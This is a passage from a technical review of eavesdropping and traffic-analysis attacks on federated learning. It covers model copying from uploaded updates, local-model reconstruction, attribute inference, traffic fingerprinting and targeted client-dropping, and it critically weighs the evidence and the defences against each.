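where $e_0$ is the error in the listener's starting estimate, $p$ the probability that the server picks the client, and $r_k$ the part of the difference in round $k$ that the listener failed to guess. In the table, $p$ is 1 and $e_0$ is 0, which gives 0.5 squared, or 0.25. They suggest that a server could choose $p$ to maximize this expression. But picking clients more or less often also changes the differences $r_k$, so the formula alone doesn't identify the best choice.

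Maity and Chakrabarti tested the idea by training LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. Eight clients each held 6,250 training pictures and uploaded only changes to their models for 30 rounds, while the listener caught half of one client's uploads. The client's model reached 55 to 63% accuracy, depending on the training settings. A listener whose estimate of the model started at zero stayed at about 10%, no better than guessing. Starting from the client's true first model raised the listener's accuracy to between 20 and 30%, but they report an accuracy of about 12% once training had settled. Catching every upload raised that figure only to 13%.

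### Who can still copy the model

This protection disappears if the listener also hears the broadcast. Adding the two messages from round 1 of the table, 5.0 and −0.3, gives 4.7, which is the client's exact model. Someone at the client's access point or on a router along the path will usually hear both. A listener might hear only the uplink, for example where the two directions take different routes across the internet, but this case is too uncommon to rely on. Even that listener can get the broadcast by enrolling a device if the system is open. A listener near the server who reads every client's uploads doesn't need the broadcast if training started from a public model, because they can average the changes just as the server does and follow the model from round to round.

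The listener in the test also used a simple method. It assumed that the server's model always matched the client's last one, and it filled in each missed upload with half of its previous estimate. Maity and Chakrabarti leave better guesses to future work, so the 13% is not a limit on what an uplink listener could achieve.

They also compared sending changes with adding noise for differential privacy, and sending changes did better, but this is little evidence about differential privacy in general. They set the privacy parameter to 100 because stricter settings badly reduced the client's accuracy. At 100, one person's data can change the probability of an output by a factor of more than $10^{43}$, so the setting guarantees practically nothing. The clients that added noise also still uploaded their full parameters, and the noise was meant to protect the data, not the model.

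The test also used an unusual measure of success, which was how accurately the listener's model classified training images that the listener had itself reconstructed. Accuracy was below 1% against clients that sent changes and 13 to 38% against the noisy clients. Guessing among ten classes would give about 10%, so a result below 1% probably reflects oddities in the reconstructed images. Sending changes hid the model better in this test, but it exposed the data slightly more, since the reconstructed images were clearer.

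Sending changes instead of full parameters doesn't reduce accuracy, so a designer may as well do it, but it can't replace encryption. It also doesn't protect traffic that has to carry full parameters, such as the fresh weights that TensorHub's trainers send to another data centre. A listener who captures one complete transfer of those weights has the model.

### A positive average can hide many exact copies

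The distinction between states and changes applies beyond federated learning. Maity and Mai (2024), in *Ensuring System-Level Protection against Eavesdropping Adversaries in Distributed Dynamical Systems*, studied any agent whose state settles over time, such as one averaging with its neighbours. They proved that an agent that broadcasts its state has zero protection, while one that broadcasts only the changes in its state keeps some protection if the listener misses messages at random. They exclude a listener who intercepts every message, because adding up all the changes gives the exact state.

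Maity and Mai's result can be worked out by hand for a listener who treats missed changes as zero. Suppose a state starts at 0 and moves by 4, 2 and 1 to reach 7, and the listener catches each message with probability 0.9. The listener's estimate is 0.7 too low on average, which contributes 0.49 to the expected squared error. The variance of the estimate contributes $0.9 \times 0.1 \times (16 + 4 + 1) = 1.89$, for a total of 2.38. Bigger steps increase the variance, so Maity and Mai note that starting far from the final state or taking a more roundabout path improves protection.

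But this listener catches all three changes 73% of the time and then knows the answer exactly, so the average error is positive only because of the other 27%. Anyone judging a system by average error should therefore also check how often the listener gets a working copy. Catching every change over thousands of rounds is much less likely, but network protocols resend lost packets, and a recorder on the path may miss very little.

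### Reconstructing the model a client would have trained alone

A listener who captures messages in both directions can also work out the model a client would have produced by training only on its own data, even though that model is never sent over the network. This local model fits the client's data more closely than the shared model does, so it reveals more about that data. Xu and Neglia (2021) introduced the attack in *What else is leaked when eavesdropping Federated Learning?*

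The closer a model is to a client's own optimum, the less the client changes it. In linear regression with squared errors, the change is a linear function of the model received, provided the client uses all its data at every step. Suppose the model has one parameter. In one round the client receives 5.0 and changes it by −0.3, and in another it receives 4.0 and changes it by +0.2. The line through these two points crosses zero at 4.4, which is where the client would have settled if it had trained alone.

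Driouich, Neglia and colleagues (2022), in *Local Model Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning and their Uses*, proved that $d+1$ such exchanges are enough to recover a model with $d$ parameters, regardless of how many local steps the client takes, and showed that no method can use substantially fewer. If the client trains on random batches of data, the recovered model is approximate and improves as the listener captures more rounds. For McMahan and colleagues' digit-recognition network, a guarantee of this kind would require more than 1.6 million rounds.

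For neural networks, Driouich and colleagues therefore used a method without a guarantee. The listener trains a second network to predict how the client will change a model it receives, then searches for the model with the smallest predicted change. In their test, the listener captured 100 of 1,000 rounds in a system with ten clients. On Adult, a collection of census records, the reconstructed model scored 88 out of 100 for similarity to the true local model, compared with 69 for the last model the client had returned. On photographs of faces, the score rose only from 55 to 57.

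A good local model lets a listener infer private attributes. Suppose the listener knows everything in a patient's insurance record except whether the patient smokes. The listener runs the model once with "smoker" and once with "non-smoker", and keeps the answer that better predicts the patient's medical charges. Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, proved that for a linear model this guess is right for at least a share

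$$1 - \frac{4E}{\theta_s^2}$$

of the records, where $E$ is the model's mean squared error on the client's data and $\theta_s$ the weight it gives to the hidden attribute. If the error is 1 and the weight is 10, the listener is right at least 96% of the time. The guess can fail only on a record where the model is off by 5 or more, and an average squared error of 1 allows at most one such record in 25.

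They then attacked small neural networks. The passive attacker used the last model the client returned. The active attacker altered the downlink for 50 extra rounds, replacing the average with a further-trained version of the client's own model, so the client in effect trained alone. The table gives the share of correct guesses.

| Hidden attribute | Older attack using gradients, passive | Using the model, passive | Using the model, active |
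|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking (insurance records, 2 clients) | 87% | 96% | 97% |
| Gender (Louisiana census, 10 clients) | 60% | 75% | 94% |
| Gender (US census, 51 clients) | 55% | 56% | 78% |

Roughly four in five people in the insurance data don't smoke, so always guessing "non-smoker" would be right about 80% of the time. The passive attack barely beat chance in the largest system, but the active attack worked in all three systems. An interceptor could run the active attack on any link that lacks integrity protection. Clients with less data were easier to attack because the model fits a small data set more closely.

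The evidence is mixed on which attack works better for classification. Driouich and colleagues found that attacks through the reconstructed local model inferred attributes better than gradient attacks on two classification tasks. Preliminary experiments by Diana and colleagues, some of whom worked on both papers, suggest that gradient attacks do better on such tasks. The later paper didn't use the earlier paper's method for neural networks, so it provides no independent support for that method.

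Similar attacks work on systems without a server. Liu and colleagues studied agents that jointly solve a set of linear equations, each knowing only one of them. For almost all starting values, someone who observes every agent's state can recover the private equations.

### Hiding the answer among mirrored questions

Someone who enrols a device can get the model even if the links are encrypted. But that device sees only what the server sends, not the other clients' replies. In *Private Sequential Learning*, Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu (2018) asked whether a learner can use this limitation to hide its result.

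In their model, the learner searches for a number $X^*$ between 0 and 1 by asking yes-or-no questions of the form "is $X^*$ at least $q$?" The listener sees the questions but not the answers. A company might search for the best price this way by testing prices on samples of customers, with a competitor posing as one of them. The quickest method is bisection, which always asks about the midpoint of the remaining interval. Its questions close in on $X^*$, so the last one gives the listener a close estimate.

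Replicated bisection hides the real search among copies of itself. Suppose $X^*$ is 0.60 and the learner uses four subintervals:

1. It asks about 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The answers yes, yes and no place $X^*$ between 0.50 and 0.75.
2. It asks about the midpoint of every quarter: 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Only the answer for 0.625 matters. It is no, so $X^*$ lies between 0.50 and 0.625.
3. It asks about the matching point in every quarter: 0.0625, 0.3125, 0.5625 and 0.8125. The answer for 0.5625 is yes, so $X^*$ lies between 0.5625 and 0.625.

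The listener has seen four identical searches. If $X^*$ was initially equally likely to be anywhere, the listener still has a one in four chance of picking the quarter that contains it. The learner asked 11 questions to narrow the answer to an interval of length 1/16, where ordinary bisection needs four.

With $L$ subintervals and a final interval of length $\epsilon$, the method takes $L\log_2\frac{1}{L\epsilon} + L - 1$ questions. *Query Complexity of Bayesian Private Learning* (2019) formally proved that the method is private.

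Xu and colleagues found a cheaper method for learners who don't mind revealing roughly where the answer is. Let $\delta$ be the length of the interval to which the listener would have to narrow the answer for the copy to be useful. The learner first uses ordinary bisection until the remaining interval has length $L\delta$, then divides that interval into $L$ parts and mirrors its questions only there. The smallest possible number of questions is approximately

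$$N \approx \log_2\frac{1}{L\delta} + L\log_2\frac{\delta}{\epsilon}$$

and their proved upper and lower limits are about $4L$ questions apart. For $L = 4$, $\epsilon = 1/1024$ and $\delta = 1/64$, their method takes 23 questions, against 35 for full replication and 10 for ordinary bisection. The listener learns that the answer lies in a particular sixteenth of the range, but has only a one in four chance of getting closer.

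The result assumes that $X^*$ is equally likely to be anywhere, that every answer is correct, and that $\delta$ lies between $2\epsilon$ and $1/L$. The listener may see every question and know the method, but does not see the answers or the learner's random choices. If some answers are wrong at random, the number of questions needed has a similar form but grows by a factor that depends on the error rate.

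Xu and colleagues also analyse a weaker guarantee, which needs only about $2L$ extra questions at most. The questions must leave at least $L$ well-separated answers possible, but these need not be equally likely. The learner tests a few tiny intervals during the search, and if one of them contains $X^*$, it continues with a fake search elsewhere. In the example above, the four tiny intervals cover only 4/1024 of the range. If $X^*$ is equally likely to be anywhere, a listener who guesses that the final search was real is right more than 99% of the time. This version is therefore suitable only against a listener who must be certain.

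### From one number to a neural network

For a model with $d$ parameters, the formula replaces $L$ with $L^{1/d}$ for each parameter. The extra effort per parameter shrinks as the model grows, and Xu and colleagues conclude that privacy takes almost no extra effort in very high dimensions. This is because they count the listener as successful only if every parameter is close to its true value. A learner could limit the listener to a one in four chance by hiding just two parameters behind one decoy each and exposing the rest. In a network with a million parameters, a copy with two wrong values might work about as well as the original, so this guarantee may not keep the listener from getting a useful model.

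In training, the learner receives gradients rather than yes-or-no answers. *Learner-Private Convex Optimization* (Xu, Xu and Yang, 2021) extends the analysis to a learner that seeks the minimum of a convex (bowl-shaped) function and receives the exact slope at each point it asks about. Hiding the answer from a listener who guesses using probabilities again multiplies the number of questions by about $L$, while the weaker guarantee again adds at most about $2L$. The weaker result requires a family of possible functions varied enough that slopes far from the minimum don't reveal its position. The stronger result assumes the function is drawn from a particular random distribution. *Optimal Query Complexity of Secure Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Tang, Ho and Liu, 2021) covers noisy gradients, with upper and lower limits on the number of questions that match up to logarithmic factors. Neither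 paper's proofs apply to neural networks, because their loss is not convex.

Jain and Krishnamurthy built a practical version for neural networks without such a proof. The server trains a real model and a decoy, and sends out one of them each round. It sends the real model mainly when it expects good responses from clients, and the decoy in most other rounds. The listener can tell the two sequences apart but doesn't know which is real, so it guesses the one that appears more often. In the hate-speech task, the listener's copy was 52% accurate, compared with 83% when the server finished the real training first and sent decoys only afterwards. The server's own model lost at most three percentage points. *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Incentivized Stochastic Covert Optimization* (2024), by the same authors, also lets the server vary what it pays clients to respond, so that it can mislead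 a listener who takes high payments as a sign of real training.

This defence leaves the listener with only two candidate models, and the listener may be able to test them. When Jain and Krishnamurthy gave the listener a data set in which 10% of the examples were hateful, the listener's accuracy rose from 52% to 69%. If one candidate is right 83% of the time and the other 52%, a few dozen labelled examples typical of the task would usually be enough to pick the better one. An enrolled device may well hold such examples, since clients join to contribute data. The decoy also uses the clients' computing time and bandwidth, and the server still needs a secure channel to deliver the finished model.

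## What encrypted traffic still reveals

Encrypting the link stops an eavesdropper from reconstructing data or copying the model, but it leaves the metadata visible. Training traffic has an unusually regular pattern, which researchers have used to work out roughly what kind of model a client is training and when it uploads. They have not shown that the pattern reveals the training data.

### The rhythm of a training round

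In most federated systems, the server waits for updates from all selected clients before averaging them. This synchronous training gives each client's traffic the same pattern. The client downloads the current model in a burst, sends almost nothing while it trains on its own data, then uploads its update in another burst. *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) points out that the client's model largely determines the size of the bursts and the length of the pause between them.

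At the usual four bytes per parameter, the size of an update is easy to calculate:

$$\text{update size in bytes} \approx 4 \times \text{number of parameters}$$

At four bytes per parameter, an update for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, is about 47 MB. An update for MobileNetV2, a smaller classifier for phones with 3.5 million parameters, is about 14 MB. These are the standard versions, which sort images into 1,000 classes. A MobileNetV2 for ten classes has a smaller last layer, and its updates are only about 9 MB, so the size can also hint at the task. Packet headers and resent packets keep a listener from counting parameters exactly, but the listener can still tell 14 MB from 47 MB. Several models can have similar sizes, though, so the total only narrows down the candidates.

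The length of the silence depends on how many examples the client has, how many times it goes through them, how much computation the model needs per example, and how fast the device is. A listener can't separate these factors from a single silence, but changes over time on one device are more informative. If the silence grows from 40 to 60 seconds while the update stays at 14 MB, the client may have about 50% more data, although an overheated phone could produce the same change.

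The bursts also show which clients took part in a round, which helps an attacker choose victims. If phones train only while charging on Wi-Fi, as McMahan and colleagues proposed, their bursts suggest when their owners are at home or asleep. The survey *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026) adds that individual transmissions stand out more on low-power networks, where devices rarely send anything.

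### Recognizing a model over Wi-Fi

*FLARE*, from December 2025, tested whether a listener at a Wi-Fi access point can distinguish two families of neural network. Convolutional networks (CNNs) slide small filters across their input and mostly process images. Recurrent networks (RNNs) read sequences, such as motion-sensor readings, one step at a time. The three clients were a Windows laptop, a MacBook and an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots and similar devices. CNNs produced occasional large bursts of traffic, while RNNs communicated more often and more regularly.

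The attack describes each stretch of traffic with two sets of features. One summarizes the whole stretch, using packets per second and the average, spread and range of packet sizes in each direction. The other counts the packets in each size range and records the size and timing of the first and last packets. A separate classifier for each set estimates how likely the traffic is to come from a CNN, and a third model combines the two estimates. The attack does the same for RNNs.

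The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of positive labels that are right) with recall (the share of true cases found). A perfect classifier scores 1. When the training data included every type of model in the test, the classifiers scored 0.99 for CNNs and 0.98 for RNNs. When the test included new types, the scores fell to 0.91 and 0.88, and about 15% of the traffic labelled as CNN came from something else. Combining the two sets of features brought no clear benefit on the test with new types, where one version that used only the summary features scored 0.93 and 0.92.

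A listener needed only a few minutes of traffic. The scores generally rose as the observation window grew from one minute to four, then stayed fairly level up to seven. Longer windows scored lower because they mixed several rounds and idle periods together.

Models within a family, such as ResNet or DenseNet, were harder to tell apart. But *FLARE*'s features don't include the total number of bytes in each upload, which would easily separate a 14 MB update from a 47 MB one. A listener who adds up the bytes might narrow down the model further than the study did.

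### Reading a 5G cell's schedule

A 5G network encrypts the data sent over the radio link, so an outsider can't see individual packets. But the base station must schedule when each device sends or receives and how much, and it never encrypts these scheduling records. A radio receiver in the area can collect them. A 14 MB upload appears as a series of permissions to send that add up to about 14 MB, and local training appears as a pause.

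Shuvo and colleagues tested this signal in July 2026 on a small 5G network with three clients. They described each five-minute window by how activity was spread over short and long timescales, how large and regular the rounds were, and how the rounds changed from one to the next. They also filled in records that the receiver had probably missed. The classifier distinguished CNNs, RNNs and transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with a macro F1 of 0.930. This is the plain average of the F1 scores for RNNs (0.98), transformers (0.92) and CNNs (0.90). With features like those in *FLARE*, adapted to the scheduling records, macro F1 was 0.834.

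The classifier was supposed to reject traffic from outside these three families as unknown, but it rejected only 11.1% of it. At that rate, if 5 of the 100 devices in a cell were training one of the three families, the classifier would also assign a family to about 84 of the other 95. The attack is therefore of little use to a listener who doesn't already know which devices are training.

### How strong the evidence is

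*Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025), the earliest of these studies, ran the server and all clients on one machine. It trained three classifiers on 16 traffic captures and tested them on 23 new ones. The best classifier got all 23 right, and the other two each made one mistake. Shuvo and Hossain acknowledge that the classifiers probably overfitted to the few deep learning models in the study. Both also worked on the two later studies, so the three studies do not independently replicate one another.

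They also suggest that a listener could identify the type of data, such as text, audio or video. Their experiment can't show this, because every CNN trained on images and every RNN on a record of sunspots. The classifiers may have detected the architecture, the data or just the model's size. *FLARE* has the same problem, since its CNNs trained only on images and its RNNs only on sequences. A listener who recognizes a CNN can reasonably guess that the data are images. Recognizing a transformer reveals less about the data, because transformers process text, images and sound.

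The Wi-Fi attack also assumes that each device trains one model at a time and keeps the same hardware address. A phone that is backing up photos or training two models would produce mixed traffic. The evidence indicates only that a listener can recognize a broad family of models on a known device under controlled conditions.

The evidence from data centres is stronger, but it comes from an observer who could see more. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) analysed traffic on a shared platform for training language models so that its operator could find slow connections. They used only the addresses, sizes and times of data transfers, plus the operator's knowledge of which chips are in which server. Machines that exchange data belong to the same job, so grouping them was enough to find 19 separate jobs among 2,880 graphics chips from one minute of records.

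The method also reveals how machines divide the work. Machines that hold successive layers of a model pass each other messages of a constant size throughout each training step. Machines that hold copies of the same layers exchange much more data at the end of the step, in pieces of varying size. In five jobs of 1,024 chips each, Jiang and colleagues classified every communicating pair correctly from one minute of records. In a separate test, they reconstructed the timing of the training steps to within 0.3%. An outsider listening on one link between data centres would see much less, but encrypting the contents of the messages wouldn't hide anything the method uses.

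### What an attacker gains

According to the Wi-Fi and 5G studies, knowing the model family enables better-targeted attacks, including ones that reconstruct training data. But reconstructing data from an update requires reading the update, so knowing the family doesn't help with this while the encryption holds. An attacker could instead train a substitute model from the same family and hope that inputs that fool it also fool the original. None of the three fingerprinting studies tests this, and an attacker can often find the exact architecture in the client software without analyzing traffic.

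Two of the studies demonstrate interference with training, which requires an active attacker. In *FLARE*'s test, the attacker left selected clients with a third of the bandwidth they needed. When one client was throttled in synchronous training, a CNN took 109% longer to reach 90% accuracy. When several were throttled in asynchronous training, where the server uses each update as soon as it arrives, it took 319% longer. RNNs slowed by only about 20% in both cases.

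Attacks based on a wrong guess were less efficient. When the attacker mistook the CNN for an RNN, the delays were only 0.1% and 40%. Mistaking the RNN for a CNN slowed the RNN more than a correct guess did, but took about 167% more effort, measured by how many clients were attacked and how severely they were throttled. Knowing the model's family therefore helps an attacker who wants to throttle as little as possible, but an interceptor who can drop all of a client's traffic doesn't need to know it.

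Shuvo and colleagues jammed a client's uploads with radio interference. In synchronous training, the average affected round took 243 seconds instead of 44 for a CNN, and 195 instead of 26 for an RNN. Total training time rose by 152% for the CNN and 157% for the RNN, while final accuracy barely changed. In asynchronous training, continuous jamming seriously damaged the CNN, but the RNN recovered from one short period of jamming.

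These results show that jamming works, but they don't show that it works better when the attacker knows the family. In synchronous training, jamming harmed both families about equally, and the results include no comparison with an attacker who didn't know the family. Such an attacker mainly needs to know which device is training and when it uploads, and the rhythm of the traffic can reveal both without a classifier.

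### Hiding size and timing

Defences against traffic analysis each hide only part of the pattern, and researchers have tested few of them on training traffic.

| Measure | What it hides | What stays visible | Tested on training traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding to a fixed size | Model size | Silences, participation | Yes |
| Fixed upload times | Length of local training | Size, participation | Not in these studies |
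| Compression | Little by itself | Relative size, silences, participation | Only together with padding |
| Dummy participation | Who contributed, if every device sends | That the system is training | Calculations only |
| Rotating identifiers | Which device it is, over time | Size and rhythm | Yes, and the listener saw through it |
| Relays with cover traffic | Who sent which packet | Which devices belong to the network | Yes, on one machine |

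Padding adds meaningless bytes until every update has the same size. To make MobileNetV2 look like ResNet-18, a client has to send 47 MB instead of 14 MB, which is 3.3 times the upload. The server has to pad its downloads too, or they will reveal the size instead. An operator with several models can reduce the extra traffic by padding small models to one size and large models to another. The listener then learns only which size group a model belongs to.

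Shuvo and colleagues compressed updates where possible and then padded them to 5 or 10 MB. This increased traffic by between 14% and 89%, but the attack still identified 79.8% of the samples correctly. It recognized every RNN sample at both sizes. It recognized 85% of the CNN samples at 10 MB but none at 5 MB, where it assigned two thirds to the wrong family and rejected the rest. The 5 MB result is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker could train a new classifier on padded traffic.

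Studies of trained language models also suggest that hiding size is not enough. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded encrypted traffic between teams of AI agents and the models they use. Without any size features, a classifier still identified a team's type of task, out of ten, with 54% to 59% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. *Whisper Leak* (2025) tested random padding, grouping pieces of text, and injecting dummy packets into a chatbot's replies. Each lowered the attack's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points, from about 98%. These percentages don't apply to training, but training traffic also has a timing pattern that padding doesn't remove.

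Fixed upload times hide how long each client takes to train. Suppose three clients finish training after 20, 35 and 60 seconds. If all of them upload at 70 seconds, a listener can't tell which was fastest. In synchronous training, this adds only 10 seconds per round, because the server would have waited 60 seconds for the slowest client anyway. A client that misses the deadline has to send a dummy update, or the listener will notice that it sent nothing. Simultaneous uploads can overload a shared link, and asynchronous training loses its main advantage, that fast clients don't have to wait.

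*FLARE* and *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* suggest randomizing the timing instead, but neither tests it. Random delays protect less than a fixed schedule because a listener can average them out. If the delays are independent and have a standard deviation of about 10 seconds, the average over 100 rounds is accurate to about 1 second.

Compressing updates saves bandwidth but does little to hide their relative sizes. Sending one byte per parameter instead of four shrinks 47 MB to about 12 MB and 14 MB to 3.5 MB, so the larger update is still 3.3 times the size of the smaller one. Making every update the same size, say 5 MB, would hide the difference. Each client would send only as many of its largest changes as fit and pad any space left over. However, dropping the other changes can hurt accuracy, especially when clients have very different data.

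### Hiding who takes part

Rotating identifiers make it harder to follow a device. *FLARE*'s attacker relies on fixed Wi-Fi hardware addresses, which some devices can randomize. A 5G network gives a device a new temporary identifier when it reconnects, but Shuvo and colleagues matched old identifiers to new ones by their timing. Two identifiers that are active at the same time must belong to different devices, and one that appears just after another disappears probably belongs to the same device. In a ten-minute recording, they correctly assigned all eight identifiers to three devices. Matching would be harder in a crowded cell, where many devices reconnect at about the same time.

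The most thorough way to hide which devices participate is for every device to upload in every round, with non-participants sending encrypted zeros. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) describes this as impractical for large systems. If a round needs contributions from only 1,000 of a million devices, having every device upload multiplies the number of uploads by 1,000.

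Hiding participation also matters for differential privacy. Many private training methods use a random batch of people in each round, and they need less noise because an observer doesn't know whether a particular person was in the batch. The analysis in *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning* (2022) therefore assumes that third parties can't see that a client is communicating. Ordinary encryption doesn't hide this, so the calculated guarantee doesn't cover someone who watches the clients' links and also receives the model through an enrolled device.

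Even revealing the size of the batch can weaken the privacy guarantee, because one person joining or leaving changes the count by one. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, mask that change by adding a random number of dummy contributions, which are all zeros and so don't change the sum.

In a calculation for a million users with an average batch of 1,000, the batch size had a standard deviation of about 32. Adding an average of 32 dummy messages, about 3% more messages, made the privacy parameter less than 1% worse than if the batch size had stayed secret. For batches of 10,000, about 100 dummies were enough. But this protects only against an observer who can count messages without knowing who sent them. A listener on one client's link still sees whether that client sent anything.

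Relays can prevent someone watching the network from seeing who sent a message. *UnlinkableDFL* (Feng, Grübl and colleagues, 2026) uses them for peer-to-peer learning, with every participant also forwarding packets for the others. The system cuts updates into packets of equal size, encrypts them in layers that reveal only the next stop to each relay, and adds dummy packets. Each relay shuffles its packets and holds them for a random time before sending them on. With all these measures in place, a passive attacker trying to link packets to their senders did no better than guessing, and the relaying didn't measurably reduce accuracy.

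Delays and forwarding accounted for most of the overhead. The learning tests ran up to 100 participants on a single server, so they don't show how the system would perform over real network links. They also used LeNet-5, which has about 60,000 parameters. ResNet-18 has nearly 200 times as many, and each relay would have to resend that data.

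## Turning overheard training traffic into a targeted attack

In 2022, Severi and colleagues showed that an attacker can damage a model's accuracy on one class while leaving the other classes almost intact. The attacker needs to know which clients take part in each round, but not what they send. The attacker finds the clients whose data train the model on that class, then drops their uploads. In a test on a text classifier with 60 clients and encrypted traffic, dropping five clients cut accuracy on the chosen class from 53% to 6%. Besides listening, the attacker must be able to drop traffic and must receive the global model after every round.

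### Scoring clients by their effect on one class

The attack works when only some clients hold examples of a class, because the model then improves on that class mainly in rounds where those clients take part. To measure the improvement, the attacker needs its own examples of the class, $D^*$. If the traffic is readable, the attacker gives client $j$ this score in round $t$:

$$L_t^j = \ell(f_{t-1}, D^*) - \ell(f_t^j, D^*)$$

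Here $\ell$ is the loss on the attacker's examples, $f_{t-1}$ is the global model the server sent out, and $f_t^j$ is the client's model after local training. A high score means the client's training made the model better at recognizing the class.

If the traffic is encrypted, the attacker uses the new global model $f_t$ instead and gives everyone who took part in the round the same score:

$$L_t = \ell(f_{t-1}, D^*) - \ell(f_t, D^*)$$

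In both cases, the attacker averages each client's scores over the rounds it joined and picks the clients with the highest averages. Suppose the traffic is encrypted and the loss starts at 2.0. Clients A and B join round 1 and the loss falls to 1.6, so both score 0.4. In round 2, B and C join and the loss rises to 1.7, so both score −0.1. In round 3, A and C join and the loss falls to 1.4, so both score 0.3. A's average is 0.35, B's is 0.15 and C's is 0.10, so A is the most likely to hold the class.

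### How many rounds the attacker needs

Most of the tests used 60 clients, of whom 10 took part in each round and 15 held the target class. In readable traffic, the attacker can score a client as soon as it appears, so it mainly has to wait until all 15 have appeared. The expected wait is roughly

$$\frac{60}{10}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{15}\right) \approx 20$$

rounds. Severi and colleagues give about 16 because they replace the sum with the natural logarithm of 15.

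In encrypted traffic, a round without any target clients would be especially useful, because it would rule out all ten participants. Such rounds are rare. Their exact probability is

$$\binom{45}{10}\Big/\binom{60}{10} \approx 4.2\%$$

or about one round in 24. (The paper's approximation, $(1-15/60)^{10}$, gives 5.6% because it ignores the fact that the server never picks the same client twice in a round.) Ruling out ten clients leaves 50, of whom 15 hold the class. A random pick from those 50 would be right 30% of the time, hardly better than the 25% the attacker started with.

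Averaging does better because it also uses the difference between rounds with many target clients and rounds with few. A client's rounds contain an average of 3.1 target clients if it holds the class (counting itself) and 2.3 if it doesn't. The attacker has to detect this difference of less than one client, and by round 30 each client has taken part only about five times.

Severi and colleagues tested this on three data sets: EMNIST (handwritten digits, with 100 clients), FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and DBPedia (encyclopedia texts in 14 categories). The table shows how many of the 15 target clients the attacker found, averaged over four runs. An attacker who picked 15 clients at random would find, on average, 2.25 on EMNIST and 3.75 on each of the other two.

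| Data | Traffic | Round 5 | Round 20 | Round 30 | Round 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | Readable | 8 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| DBPedia | Encrypted | 5.25 | 9 | 10 | 11.75 |
| FashionMNIST | Readable | 9 | 14.75 | 14.75 | 15 |
| FashionMNIST | Encrypted | 5.5 | 8.5 | 9 | 11 |
| EMNIST | Readable | 4.25 | 12 | 14.25 | 14 |
| EMNIST | Encrypted | 3 | 3.75 | 4.75 | 7 |

They suggest that the harder tasks were easier to attack because the model forgets the target class in rounds without the clients that hold it, which makes the loss jump. The set-up also helped the attacker by dividing the data in a way that would be rare in practice. The target class made up 50 to 60% of the data of the clients that held it, and no other client had any.

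### How much damage dropping does

Waiting longer improves the ranking but gives the model more time to learn the class. In the encrypted tests, the attacker started dropping uploads at round 30. The table gives the final accuracy on the target class, in percent, when 15 clients held it.

| Data | No attack | 5 dropped, readable | 5 dropped, encrypted | 5 dropped at random | 15 dropped, encrypted | 15 dropped at random |
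|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 53 | 1 | 6 | 54 | 0 | 45 |
| FashionMNIST | 55 | 23 | 38 | 53 | 1 | 50 |
| EMNIST | 80 | 74 | 78 | 82 | 71 | 82 |

Encryption barely protected the class on DBPedia, where an attacker who knew five of the target clients from the start and dropped all their uploads also brought accuracy down to 6%. It helped a lot on EMNIST, where dropping 15 clients lowered accuracy by only nine percentage points, compared with 78 when the traffic was readable.

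The damage also varied between classes. Dropping five clients under encryption lowered accuracy on another FashionMNIST class only from 95% to 94%. The attack is most dangerous for classes that are hard to learn and that few clients have data for.

The paper's introduction reports that dropping five clients cut accuracy from 87% to 17%. That result is for unencrypted traffic and a different DBPedia class, after 300 rounds of training instead of 200. With encrypted traffic, the more realistic case, accuracy on the same class fell to 22%, so the 17% figure is only a slight exaggeration.

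Overall accuracy fell by about 1% on average under encryption and 3.88% with readable traffic. In one of the longer encrypted DBPedia tests, accuracy on the target class fell from 54% to 12% and overall accuracy from 94% to 91%. DBPedia has 14 equally common classes, so a 42-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by exactly 3 points, and the other 13 must have been almost unaffected. An operator who tracks each class separately would see the target class's drop at once.

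### What the attacker needs besides the traffic

An outsider can't calculate the scores without the global model, and dropping clients at random instead did little harm in the tests. When traffic is encrypted, the attacker therefore depends on a device it has enrolled as a client.

Severi and colleagues assume that this device receives the model every round, but in ordinary federated averaging only the clients picked for a round receive it. One enrolled device among 60 clients would therefore get the model in one round out of six. About 40 different clients would typically take part between copies, so the scores would be much less informative. Enrolling more devices would shorten the time between copies.

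Scale is a bigger problem for the attacker, because systems that let anyone enrol tend to be large. If a server picks 1,000 phones out of a million each round, a given phone takes part about once in 1,000 rounds, so the attacker has almost nothing to average. A group of 60 hospitals would suit the method much better but wouldn't let a stranger join. The tests had at most 100 clients, so they don't show that the attack works on a large network of phones. The best-placed attacker is probably a participant in a small system who can also interfere with the other participants' network traffic.

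The attack can work when the attacker sees only some of the clients. In a FashionMNIST test with encrypted traffic, an attacker who could observe 20 of the 60 clients reduced accuracy on the target class by about 44%, which would take it from 55% to roughly 31%. The attack did less damage when the attacker was likely to observe fewer of the target clients.

The damage also depends on how the server handles missing updates. Severi and colleagues assume that it averages whatever arrives and continues without the rest. A server that waits for the missing updates loses time instead of accuracy, as happened when Shuvo and colleagues jammed clients in synchronous training. Asynchronous training can't wait like this, and the damage can outlast the attack. After one short period of jamming, an RNN's loss kept rising for about 15 more updates before it recovered.

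A server can also watch for clients that repeatedly fail to answer. If the attacker dropped the same five clients from round 30 to round 200, the server would pick each of them about 28 times and never receive an update from any of them. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) warns that dropping clients with unusual data can skew a model, and recommends tracking dropouts over time. It adds that giving the remaining clients more weight may reduce the damage, though fairness is hard to guarantee when many drop out.

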